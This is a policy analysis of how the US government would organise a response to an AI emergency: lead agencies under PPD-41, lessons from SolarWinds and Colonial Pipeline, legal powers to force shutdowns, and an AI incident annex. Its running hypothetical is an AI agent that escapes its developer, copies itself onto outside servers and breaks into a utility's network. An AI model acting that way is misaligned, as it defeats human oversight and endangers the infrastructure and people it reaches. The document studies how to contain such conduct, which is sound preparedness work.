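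- Intelligence support deals with what the government knows. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Analysts combine the agencies' information about the threat and identify what is missing.

This division saves time at the start. On Friday night the FBI could begin tracing the agent's copies while CISA helped the utility, and neither would have to wait for the President to choose a lead.

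When hackers attack a federal agency, that agency also manages the effects on its own operations, customers and staff. Private companies normally do this themselves, and federal responders generally let them decide how to notify the public and other affected businesses.

Deferring to the company makes sense when it is only a victim. But in a loss of control, the developer would also be the source of the problem. It might want to say nothing until it understood what had happened, even if other utilities needed a warning that night. Under PPD-41, officials can make a public statement if it serves a significant federal interest, but they are expected to coordinate it with the company as far as possible.

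### The two groups that connect the leads

The White House's Cyber Response Group handles policy. The President's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" chairs it, and its members are senior officials from the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the main intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Commerce is included even though its Secretary has no regular seat on the NSC. The group reviews the response, considers options, plans public messages and resolves disputes that lower groups send up. It takes harder questions to the NSC's Deputies Committee.

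A Cyber Unified Coordination Group handles operations. Officials set one up for a particular incident, and any of these events can trigger it:

- the NSC's Principals Committee or Deputies Committee, or the Cyber Response Group, orders it;
- at least two of the agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group ask for it;
- a significant incident affects infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as especially critical, because a cyber incident there could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

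If the White House were slow to react, Commerce and Energy could start a coordination group themselves. An incident at a large power company might trigger one automatically, but a small local utility is less likely to be on the Secretary's list.

The group normally includes the three leads and the agency responsible for the affected sector, such as the Department of Energy for an electric utility or the Environmental Protection Agency for a water utility. States, foreign governments and companies can also join. The members agree on priorities and tasks, share intelligence and keep their public statements consistent. If the incident has physical effects, they form a combined group with the officials managing those effects. In a blackout, for example, the FBI and CISA would work in the same group as FEMA.

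As in other Unified Coordination Groups, each agency keeps "operational control" of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. So the FBI couldn't send CISA's technicians to a different utility, and CISA couldn't order the FBI to stop watching a server and shut it down. PPD-41 doesn't name a chair for the group. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision of the plan for carrying out the directive, suggests only that CISA could act as the group's secretariat.

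Obama also required each agency that regularly attends the Cyber Response Group to have procedures for an incident too big for its normal staff, including a trained senior executive to represent it. After a coordination group dissolves, the Cyber Response Group's chair orders a review and should receive a report within 30 days. Agencies then have to correct their plans.

### Deciding how serious an incident is

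The government uses its six-level severity scale to decide how much of this system to use. Under CISA's draft plan, agencies may start using parts of it at level two, for incidents that could affect national security, the economy or public safety. They normally use the full system for incidents at level three or above, which count as "significant". The agencies in the Cyber Response Group choose the level by consensus, and if they disagree, the NSC decides.

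Officials have to use judgment in assigning a level, considering how far an incident has spread as well as what the intruder has done. They could easily disagree about the test case. CISA might see a break-in at one utility that has kept its power on and rate it level two. Someone who knew what the agent could do might expect it to be in twenty utilities by Sunday. A rating based only on the damage so far would be too low, but CISA's draft allows agencies to consider intelligence about the threat.

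A high rating could also help release money. Under the Cyber Response and Recovery Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident after consulting the National Cyber Director and finding that other available resources are probably not enough. CISA then coordinates all federal asset response to the incident and can draw on a special fund. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it. For an incident on computer networks, such a declaration is more useful than the Stafford Act because no governor has to ask for help. The fund pays for cyber response and recovery, but it is less clear that it would pay for a long study of an AI model.

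The plan is out of date. CISA's predecessor published the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016, and President Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for an update. CISA (2024) released a draft update on December 16, 2024, five weeks before Biden left office, and later extended the public comment period to February 14, 2025. In August 2025 the agency's web page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still described the update as a draft. CISA does not appear to have published a final version since, which would make the 2016 plan the latest finished one.

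PPD-41 still seems to be in force, as there is no public sign that President Trump has revoked it. In March 2025 he ordered a review of national preparedness and response policies in Executive Order 14239, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The national security adviser had 240 days to recommend which policies to revise, cancel or replace. The order listed HSPD-5 and PPD-44 among them but not PPD-41, though the list was not exhaustive and the review could have covered PPD-41 too.

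### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

The government used two of these coordination groups in the winter of 2020–21. Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds and used the company's network-management software to get into several federal agencies. The intruders had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, but the breach became public only in December 2020. CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies on December 13, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, and the NSC activated a coordination group three days later.

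In March 2021, while agencies were still investigating the earlier incident, Microsoft reported that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The White House later linked the hackers to China's Ministry of State Security. The government formed a second group for this incident. In both groups, the NSA supported CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

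The White House soon stood both groups down. Its *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021), issued on April 19, explains that many more organizations had installed patches and the number of victims had fallen. The agencies would handle the remaining work through their normal procedures.

The Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the agencies found it easier to coordinate, with each other and with companies, when they had one central forum. Working with companies also made the response more efficient, and the Exchange group involved companies more than earlier groups had. But agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

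Sharing information was harder. According to FedScoop's *Federal agencies struggled to share information in SolarWinds aftermath, GAO finds*, one official from the Director of National Intelligence's office told GAO that different classification levels made sharing slow and difficult among law enforcement, companies and intelligence agencies. Officials from that office and CISA blamed the delays largely on legal restrictions, according to SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. People often had to email information about the flaws because they weren't using automated channels.

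These findings support having a central group but don't show that three leads work better than one. A single lead would have faced the same classification rules and missing records. GAO also had no similar incident under a single lead to compare with these two.

SolarWinds was a slower emergency than the test case. The Russian hackers were spying and had already had almost two years, so taking three more days to activate a group probably made little difference. An agent that copies itself could spread a long way in three days. But CISA issued its directive without waiting for the group, and it wouldn't have to wait in an AI emergency either.

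In April 2021, as part of the Exchange response, the FBI got a court's permission to delete "web shells" from hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States. Some hackers had left behind these small programs, which let them back in even after the owner had installed Microsoft's patch. A similar step could be useful against an escaped AI agent, but an agent that kept moving would be harder to remove this way because the FBI would need to know where its copies were.

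### Colonial Pipeline

Less than three weeks after those groups stood down, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company, which supplied almost half of the East Coast's fuel, shut down its pipeline for several days, and drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast.

The FBI investigated the hackers and in June recovered roughly half of the $4.4 million ransom. But the most urgent problem was fuel, and the White House chose the Energy Department to lead the federal response. The Transportation Department relaxed the limits on truck drivers' working hours so they could deliver more fuel.

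This was close to a compromise between one lead and several. Agencies kept their usual jobs in the cyber investigation, while one department coordinated the overall response. The government could do the same if an AI agent caused a blackout, with the Department of Energy or FEMA coordinating help for customers while the FBI and CISA dealt with the agent. It would be harder to choose an overall lead while the agent was still spreading but nobody had lost power.

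Colonial also showed that a lead agency may not get the first call. CISA's acting director told senators that the company had not contacted CISA and that the FBI had brought it in. PPD-41 requires whichever federal agency first learns of a cyber incident to notify the others quickly. If the developer called someone at CAISI about the break-in, that duty should apply. It is less certain that the duty would apply to an escaped agent that had paid for its servers and not yet broken into anything.

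### How well the cyber system fits AI

PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that actually or imminently endangers computers, networks, the information on them, or the infrastructure they control. The theft of a model fits this well, since the thief has taken confidential information. So does a hacking campaign that uses AI. An attack with a biological weapon that AI helped design would mostly fall outside the definition, as would AI-driven AI research moving too fast for a company to secure. The escaped agent clearly falls inside it once it enters the utility's network.

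The system covers the five jobs in the test case unevenly.

| Job | What the cyber system provides | What an AI emergency would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the warning | Reporting lines at CISA and the FBI, and a duty to notify other agencies | Someone on duty who understands AI models |
| Assess the model | Investigators' evidence and intelligence on attackers | An agency responsible for finding out what the model can do |
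| Stop the agent or compel others to | The FBI, which looks for ways to disrupt the threat | Enough legal power over the developer and cloud companies |
| Protect the victims | CISA and the agency responsible for the sector | FEMA, if services fail |
| Speak to the public and to allies | Shared messages, and a role for the State Department | One main spokesperson |

The biggest gap in expertise is in assessing the model. In an ordinary hacking case, investigators try to find out who the attackers are and what they want, to help predict their next move. They may have dealt with the same group before. With an escaped agent, they would probably know within minutes which company had built it, but they would still need to know how well it could hide, whether it could improve its own code, and what it would do if it lost access to some of its servers. None of the three leads is mainly responsible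 for answering those questions.

The other gap is legal power over the developer. A company that has been hacked usually wants the government's help, so the cyber system can rely heavily on cooperation. CISA's draft plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. An AI developer might be less willing to share its model, records and private messages if they could show that it had ignored warnings. PPD-41 gave agencies no new legal powers, so putting the developer in a coordination group wouldn't oblige it to hand anything over.

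Even a willing company may worry about who will see what it shares. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration eliminated the legal framework for confidential discussions about infrastructure between government and industry. In early 2026 the administration was reportedly considering a new one. Without clear protection, a developer's lawyers might tell its engineers to say as little as possible when the FBI and CISA most needed to talk to them.

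### Adding a fourth lead

A President could fill the gap in expertise by adding a fourth lead for assessing the model. CAISI would be a natural choice, with support from the NSA. CAISI's staff would learn from the developer what the agent could do, test a copy in a secure computing facility, and tell the other leads how the agent might react to each step they were considering. This wouldn't require a new law, because Obama assigned the existing roles by directive, in PPD-41. Trump could amend it or issue a similar directive for AI.

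Naming CAISI as a lead would put it in the coordination group from the start. The group can already invite any federal agency, but somebody would have to realize that CAISI was needed. As a lead, CAISI would also have to coordinate other agencies' work on its part of the response. Otherwise CAISI, the NSA and an Energy Department laboratory might all ask the developer's few experts the same questions on the same night.

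Naming a lead in advance would also force it to prepare. The White House told CISA in 2025 to revise its playbooks for AI, which should help responders who encounter an unfamiliar system, but a playbook can't supply people who have already tested that system. A fourth lead would need its own duty officer, agreements about access to models, and a list of experts it could borrow.

This would be difficult for CAISI, which has only about 30 staff. The NSA has many more people, but its classification rules are like those that slowed the sharing of information after SolarWinds. It may be best for CAISI to lead and the NSA to do much of the classified work, though the two agencies are rivals and might not accept this easily. If the White House moves CAISI's senior officials out of Commerce, as it was reportedly planning in October, it would need to decide whether those officials or the department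 held the lead.

### Whether anyone would decide

The main objection to several leads is that nobody would be in charge, and adding a fourth would create more chances for disagreement. If CISA, the FBI and CAISI disagreed about when to disconnect the utility's network, each could be right about its own part of the problem, but none could overrule the others.

Supporters of the cyber system can reply that the White House settles disputes between agencies. The Cyber Response Group has to resolve disputes that a coordination group sends up. If it can't, they can go to the NSC's committees and then to the President. A single lead in Commerce or Homeland Security would also need the White House, because it couldn't give orders to the FBI either. Having several leads therefore sacrifices less authority than it might seem to.

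Having several leads does make it less clear who should notice a problem. A single lead would be responsible for noticing that the FBI and CISA disagreed and for getting a decision quickly. With four leads, each might keep trying to persuade the others, or assume that somebody else had already called the White House. A President could reduce this risk by choosing one of them to chair the coordination group and requiring the chair to escalate any urgent dispute within, say, half an hour. The chair wouldn't need the power to settle the dispute.

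The reply also depends on a White House group that works. The first Trump administration abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator in 2018. Congress created the post of National Cyber Director three years later, and the director would be an obvious choice to chair the Cyber Response Group. But Sean Cairncross, who has held that job, is leaving the government. Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*, reported on November 19 that Cairncross had been close to Trump but lost favor while clashing with other officials over AI security. A new or acting director might have little influence over those officials if they had to settle an argument about an escaped agent.

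Some experts thought the office was too weak even before that. In *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2025) recommended that Trump and Congress first strengthen the National Cyber Director's authority and second restore CISA's staff and funding. A year later CISA was still recovering from its cuts, as Geller (2026) reported in October in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*. So both the office that would probably settle disputes and the agency that leads asset response are weaker than the system requires.

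Trump could ask the Super Intelligence Force to settle disputes instead. But its leader, Jay Clayton, also runs the office that leads intelligence support under PPD-41. If the FBI wanted to shut down a server and Clayton's analysts wanted to keep watching it, Clayton would judge a dispute involving his own office. Unless Trump said beforehand which White House group had the final word, the FBI might take the same dispute to the Cyber Response Group and hope for a different answer.

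## Which agency has legal power over an AI developer in an emergency

PPD-44 favors choosing the agency with the most statutory authority as the lead, but Congress has not passed a law that lets any department order an AI developer to shut down a model, or a cloud company to stop running one. In the test case, the government would have to use powers that Congress granted for exports, wartime production, sanctions, communications networks and ordinary crime.

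In Executive Order 14409, the White House said it was not imposing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it left departments' existing legal powers in place. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a license for two models.

### How Commerce took two models offline

Export controls allow Commerce to require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, or releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act quickly by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales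 of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day.

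Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relayed reporting by Politico. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls since before Fable's release.

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

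The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government's ultimatum came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The two sides also disagree about the danger. Anthropic argues in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too.

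Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, whatever they used the models for.

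A more basic doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce needed more authority.

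Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under Commerce's rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs isn't an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

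A better argument is that some of a model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers this arguable. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he calls the government's authority plausible but doubts that remote use of a model is an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

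An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Anthropic itself didn't go to court. It chose to work with the government instead, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the improved safeguards. Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back, but set no criteria for doing so and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

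The letter worked because Anthropic obeyed it. According to Dawn, it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and few companies would risk those to test its legal basis. In an emergency, an agency whose legal power is doubtful could still get a developer to act before a court ruled.

### What an export letter could do about an escaped agent

Export controls fit the test case better than they fitted Fable in one respect. If the agent has copied itself to foreign servers, the weights have probably left the country too, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest example of a technology that export law could cover. But a license requirement only stops a company from sending the weights abroad. It can't bring back a copy that is already there, and in this case the developer never decided to send one.

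A letter to the developer also wouldn't shut down the American servers, because other companies own them. BIS extended its rules to some data centers in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers using advanced chips can now trigger a license requirement if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. But an agent that escaped from an American developer would not normally be one of those customers.

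A broad letter could make the response harder. If it covered foreign employees, as the June letter did, it could lock out engineers who understood the agent. If the agent ran on a model that the developer also sold, switching it off for everyone might take the model away from security teams who were using it to search their networks. When Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, the government approved the model for American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

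### Powers that belong to the President

Congress gave several of the broadest emergency powers to the President, who can delegate some of them to departments. One source of these powers is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that officials have already threatened to use against an AI developer. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the government might invoke the Act unless the company dropped its limits on military use of its models.

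According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Act lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers' orders, which is routine. The Act also lets the government make a company accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. In the test case, a priority order might get investigators computing power or help from the developer's engineers.

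The power to allocate comes closest to a shutdown order. The President could argue that, under this power, a cloud company must provide no servers to the accounts the agent is using. But presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War, and courts are often skeptical when the government claims a sweeping new power from vague wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise seriously disrupt the civilian market. That finding would be a strange basis for switching servers off.

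The Act's power to collect information might be more useful. President Biden used it in an order, no longer in force, that made AI companies report on their training and safety tests. A similar order could require the developer to report what it knew about the agent, although officials would need to have the questions ready.

Most of the Act may be about to expire. Most of its powers were due to end on September 30, 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. In early September, Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government until the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final law kept the draft's date, the President will lose most of these powers within a week unless Congress extends them again.

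The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is better suited to foreign companies. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The government, usually through Treasury, can then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. If a foreign cloud company refused to shut down the agent's copies, Treasury could threaten to cut it off from American business.

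That threat might persuade the company, but it is not an order to turn off a server. The Act is much weaker inside the United States, where an American developer's agent might be using an American company's servers, with no foreign interest in either. The Act also protects trade in "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review suggests that AI models and their answers might qualify.

The emergency communications power looks the most like an off switch. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations in a range of emergencies, but close or take over facilities for "wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress wrote these provisions long before the internet, so it is unclear whether a cloud data center counts as a wire facility. Even if it does, Trump would have to proclaim a threat of war over an American company's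 software, and closing a whole data center could shut down the computer systems of hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the agent.

### What a court could authorize

The Justice Department could use a more ordinary power, the warrant, on the first night. If the FBI can show a judge probable cause that a server holds evidence of a crime, or that someone used it to commit one, the judge can issue a warrant to search or seize it. Judges can approve warrants by phone, outside working hours. The FBI also has a precedent for changing privately owned computers remotely, since a court let it remove web shells from some in 2021.

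The agent's break-in at the utility would help justify a warrant, but it might not be a crime. Federal hacking law generally requires a person to have gained access intentionally or knowingly, and in the test case nobody told the agent to enter the network. On Friday night investigators couldn't yet rule out that someone had given that instruction, so a judge might well approve the warrant. Further warrants could be harder to get once the evidence showed that the agent had acted alone.

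The FBI would also need to tell the judge which servers it wanted to search. A cloud company could search its whole network far more easily than the FBI could, but a judge might refuse to make it build a tool to do so. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, under an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own authority. One judge refused because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power.

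Homeland Security has less power here than Justice or Commerce because CISA's directives bind only civilian federal agencies. Once the President declares a grid security emergency, the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies that run critical parts of the grid, such as electric utilities, to take emergency measures. Those measures could include disconnecting the systems the agent had entered, but the Secretary can't give such orders to the developer or a cloud company.

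### Who could order a shutdown tonight

The answer depends on who owns the machines.

| What has to happen tonight | Who could order it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops offering a model to customers | Commerce, indirectly, through an export letter | A court might later decide that using a model remotely is not an export |
| The developer shuts down copies on its own machines | No department clearly can; the FBI could seize machines with a warrant | The FBI would need evidence of a crime |
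| An American cloud company switches off the agent's servers | No department acting alone; the FBI with a warrant, or possibly the President | The FBI must identify the servers, and the President's powers are untested for this |
| A foreign cloud company switches off the agent's servers | Nobody in Washington; the President could threaten sanctions | The host country would have to give the order |
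| An electric utility disconnects infected systems | The Energy Secretary, after the President declares a grid security emergency | The power covers only critical parts of the electric grid |

The developer itself reported the escape, so it would probably shut down its own copies without an order. Many cloud companies would do the same after a phone call, and their contracts may already allow them to suspend a customer who is attacking others. A company might still want a formal order, because it could face a claim for damages if it switched off the wrong customer's servers. The Defense Production Act protects companies from such claims when they obey an order under it, but a request from CISA would not.

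The hardest case is an American cloud company that refuses to act when the FBI doesn't yet have enough evidence for a warrant. No department clearly has the power to compel it. Trump could try to use the Defense Production Act or the communications power, but government lawyers would have to defend a reading of either that no court has tested. If the server were abroad and the company refused, even the President would have to rely on sanctions or another government.

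### Whether legal power should decide the lead

Putting an agency with legal power in charge has advantages. Its lawyers know what they can order and what evidence they need, and its head can sign the order without persuading another secretary. Companies also take such an agency's requests more seriously. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the release of its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. The letter may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, though the company described the limit as a short-term step toward a wider release.

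But this argument doesn't clearly favor any of the proposed leads. Commerce has the best tool for restricting a commercial model. Justice has the best tool for dealing with an American server, but hardly anyone proposes having the Attorney General also coordinate help for a utility's customers. The other broad powers belong to the President, which strengthens the case for a White House lead, but the national security adviser could not use them without the President's approval.

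Supporters of a different lead agency can reply that it could borrow the powers it needed, and the June episode suggests this can work. Horizon points out that Trump gave BIS no task in either of that month's AI security documents. But Lutnick supplied the legal power for a decision that the President's advisers drove.

This happened again in November, when BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips and described it as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury, the Council and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, were evidently able to share Commerce's legal power, at least when they had time to prepare.

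The President can also reassign some powers in advance. In September, Trump changed an earlier order to let the Interior and Energy Departments each use certain energy powers under the Defense Production Act, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). A similar order could let the chosen lead collect information from AI developers or give its contracts priority.

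Borrowing another agency's legal power is less reliable without the President's support. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin could ask Lutnick for an export letter but couldn't make him sign one, and neither could approve a warrant in place of a judge. A borrowed power also keeps the limits Congress set. Commerce could act against Fable only by restricting foreigners, so a cloud company that could separate its foreign customers from its American ones might obey a similar letter and still leave the agent running in the United States.

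On balance, legal power is a weak reason for choosing a lead now, because no department has enough of it and a lead with the President's support can use most of the powers that exist across departments. It would be a much stronger reason if Congress authorized one agency to order developers and cloud companies to carry out an emergency shutdown. Anthropic objected to the June letter but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Such a law would help in the test case only if it also covered models that a company uses internally and has never deployed.

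Until then, the lead will need lawyers from Commerce and Justice on the first call. Those lawyers could write most of an export letter and a warrant application before any emergency, leaving blanks for the model and the servers. In June the government took about a day to go from a warning to a signed letter, and an agent copying itself could spread in that time.

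## Putting the roles into an AI annex to the National Response Framework

Choosing a lead agency helps only if the people who need to call it know which agency it is. For several other hazards, the government publishes plans that assign roles in advance, so a reactor operator or a governor can look up who leads. It has not published one for AI. The natural place to assign these roles would be an incident annex, a supplement to federal response plans that covers one kind of hazard. The administration could write one without a new law.

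### From the Framework down to the annexes

The NRF is at the top of this planning system. In the Homeland Security Act of 2002, Congress called for a single national response plan to replace several older ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Response Framework*. FEMA released the fourth edition in October 2019, drawing on lessons from the 2017 hurricanes and wildfires (FEMA 2019). There is no public sign of a fifth, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry, *National Response Framework*, still describes the fourth.

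The NRF takes an "all-hazards" approach, meaning that agencies organize themselves in much the same way whatever the emergency. It is always in effect, but officials have to activate its emergency support functions, which group agencies by the kind of help they give. Function 13, for example, covers public safety and security, and function 15 covers public information. Each function has a coordinating agency, with other agencies in primary and supporting roles.

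FEMA added function 14, for business and infrastructure, when it issued the fourth edition of the framework. In the test case, function 14 could help officials reach utilities and cloud companies, because its staff already exchange information with businesses during disasters. But none of the functions covers studying or stopping an AI system. Outside the Stafford Act, a lead agency can ask FEMA to activate the functions it needs, if someone funds them, or organize the response another way.

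The Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan sits one level below the NRF and explains how agencies carry it out. When FEMA published the plan in March 2023, it had five incident annexes, covering food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical spills. An AI annex would join them. If the utility in the test case supplied electricity and the power failed, the power outage annex would apply, but it would not help find the agent's other copies.

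FEMA reviews the operational plan every four years, so the next review is due around March 2027. Planners can develop new incident annexes, including classified ones, as part of the review, and significant changes go to senior officials from across the government. Supporters of an AI annex will therefore have a convenient opportunity to propose one within a few months.

The system may be about to change, however. In March 2025 the White House ordered a preparedness review, partly to "move away from an all-hazards approach". The review also covers how lead agencies divide their roles, according to JD Supra's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. The results were due in November 2025, but the White House does not appear to have published them. A move away from all-hazards planning could favor a separate plan for AI, but drafters would not want to attach one to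 a framework that the President was about to replace. FEMA, which would do much of the drafting, also faces an uncertain future.

### How existing annexes choose a lead

The nuclear annex is the most useful model because it covers accidents, thefts and attacks that fall to many different agencies. FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) generally gives the lead to the agency that owns, authorizes or regulates the source of the danger. The result depends heavily on where the material came from:

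- The NRC leads if the incident involves a reactor or material that it licenses.
- The Defense Department or the Energy Department leads if a nuclear weapon was in its custody.
- NASA leads if one of its spacecraft drops radioactive material on the United States.
- The Energy Department leads if someone has accidentally lost or found radioactive material.
- The Environmental Protection Agency leads if the operator of an unlicensed facility can't respond, and takes many other cases that no listed agency covers.
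- Homeland Security, through FEMA, leads if the incident was intentional, whatever the source.

This works because responsibility for the material is usually settled long before an incident. The same rule would work for some AI systems. The Defense Department would lead if an agent escaped from one of its networks, and the Energy Department would lead if one escaped from a national laboratory. But no federal agency licenses a private developer's research agent, so the rule does not identify a lead agency in the test case. The nuclear annex assigns an agency to cases the rule doesn't cover, and an AI annex would need to do the same.

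The rule for intentional incidents creates another difficulty, because officials may not know at first whether anyone meant to cause harm. Under US policy, agencies treat any possible terrorist incident as a real one until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI director, decides otherwise. If investigators in the test case suspected that a terrorist had directed the agent, an annex modeled on the nuclear one would put Homeland Security in charge on Friday night. The department might then have to hand over the lead on Sunday, once the FBI concluded that the agent had acted alone.

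Biological incidents raise the same problem, since doctors may treat patients for days before anyone knows whether an outbreak is natural. The Department of Health and Human Services leads the federal public health response and keeps that role whatever the cause turns out to be. The FBI investigates if it suspects an attack. This arrangement suits a loss of control better, because finding and stopping the agent's copies is much the same whether or not a person released it.

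FEMA also allows more than one lead in a nuclear incident. After an accident at a commercial reactor, the NRC remains the main federal authority inside the plant, but FEMA may coordinate the federal response if the effects spread beyond it. An AI annex could divide authority in a similar way, with one agency overseeing the study of the model at the developer's premises and another coordinating help at the utility.

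The nuclear rules on notification would be easy to copy. Companies with NRC licenses must report incidents to the NRC and to state and local governments, and the lead agency then informs Homeland Security's operations center. If a state asks the wrong federal agency for help, that agency must notify the right one. If the same rule covered AI companies, a developer could warn a contact at Treasury, and Treasury would have to notify the lead agency.

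### What Congress has already required

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, already requires a related annex. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, the Secretary of Homeland Security must add a catastrophic-incident annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. Each annex must include a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, working with states and charities, and getting help from allies. In preparing it, the Secretary must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state governments may barely be working, and that the military is too busy to help much.

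These assumptions would suit an AI attack that shut down much of the country, but not the test case on Friday night, when one utility has an intruder and may still be serving its customers normally. So the required annex could cover the worst outcomes of an AI emergency, but officials would need something else for the hours when they might still prevent those outcomes.

AI comes into the Act more directly through a report on global catastrophic risk that Homeland Security must send Congress every ten years. To prepare it, the Secretary must consult experts on several threats, including "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". That passage doesn't name AI, but the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) gives the abuse of AI as an example of an emerging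 risk.

That committee's version of the bill would have put the President in charge of the annex, supported by an interagency committee with a White House co-chair. Congress gave the job to Homeland Security instead. The U.S. Code's list of officials to consult includes the national security adviser and the head of NIST, but not the Director of National Intelligence, who was on the Senate committee's list. Homeland Security can still consult the current director, Jay Clayton, because the law lets it add anyone else it considers appropriate.

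There is no public sign that Homeland Security has written the annex. The Act sets no deadline for it, and FEMA's duty to hold an exercise begins only when the annex exists. The Senate committee's bill would have made the strategy public, but the final section on the annex doesn't require publication, so the department could have written the annex without releasing it.

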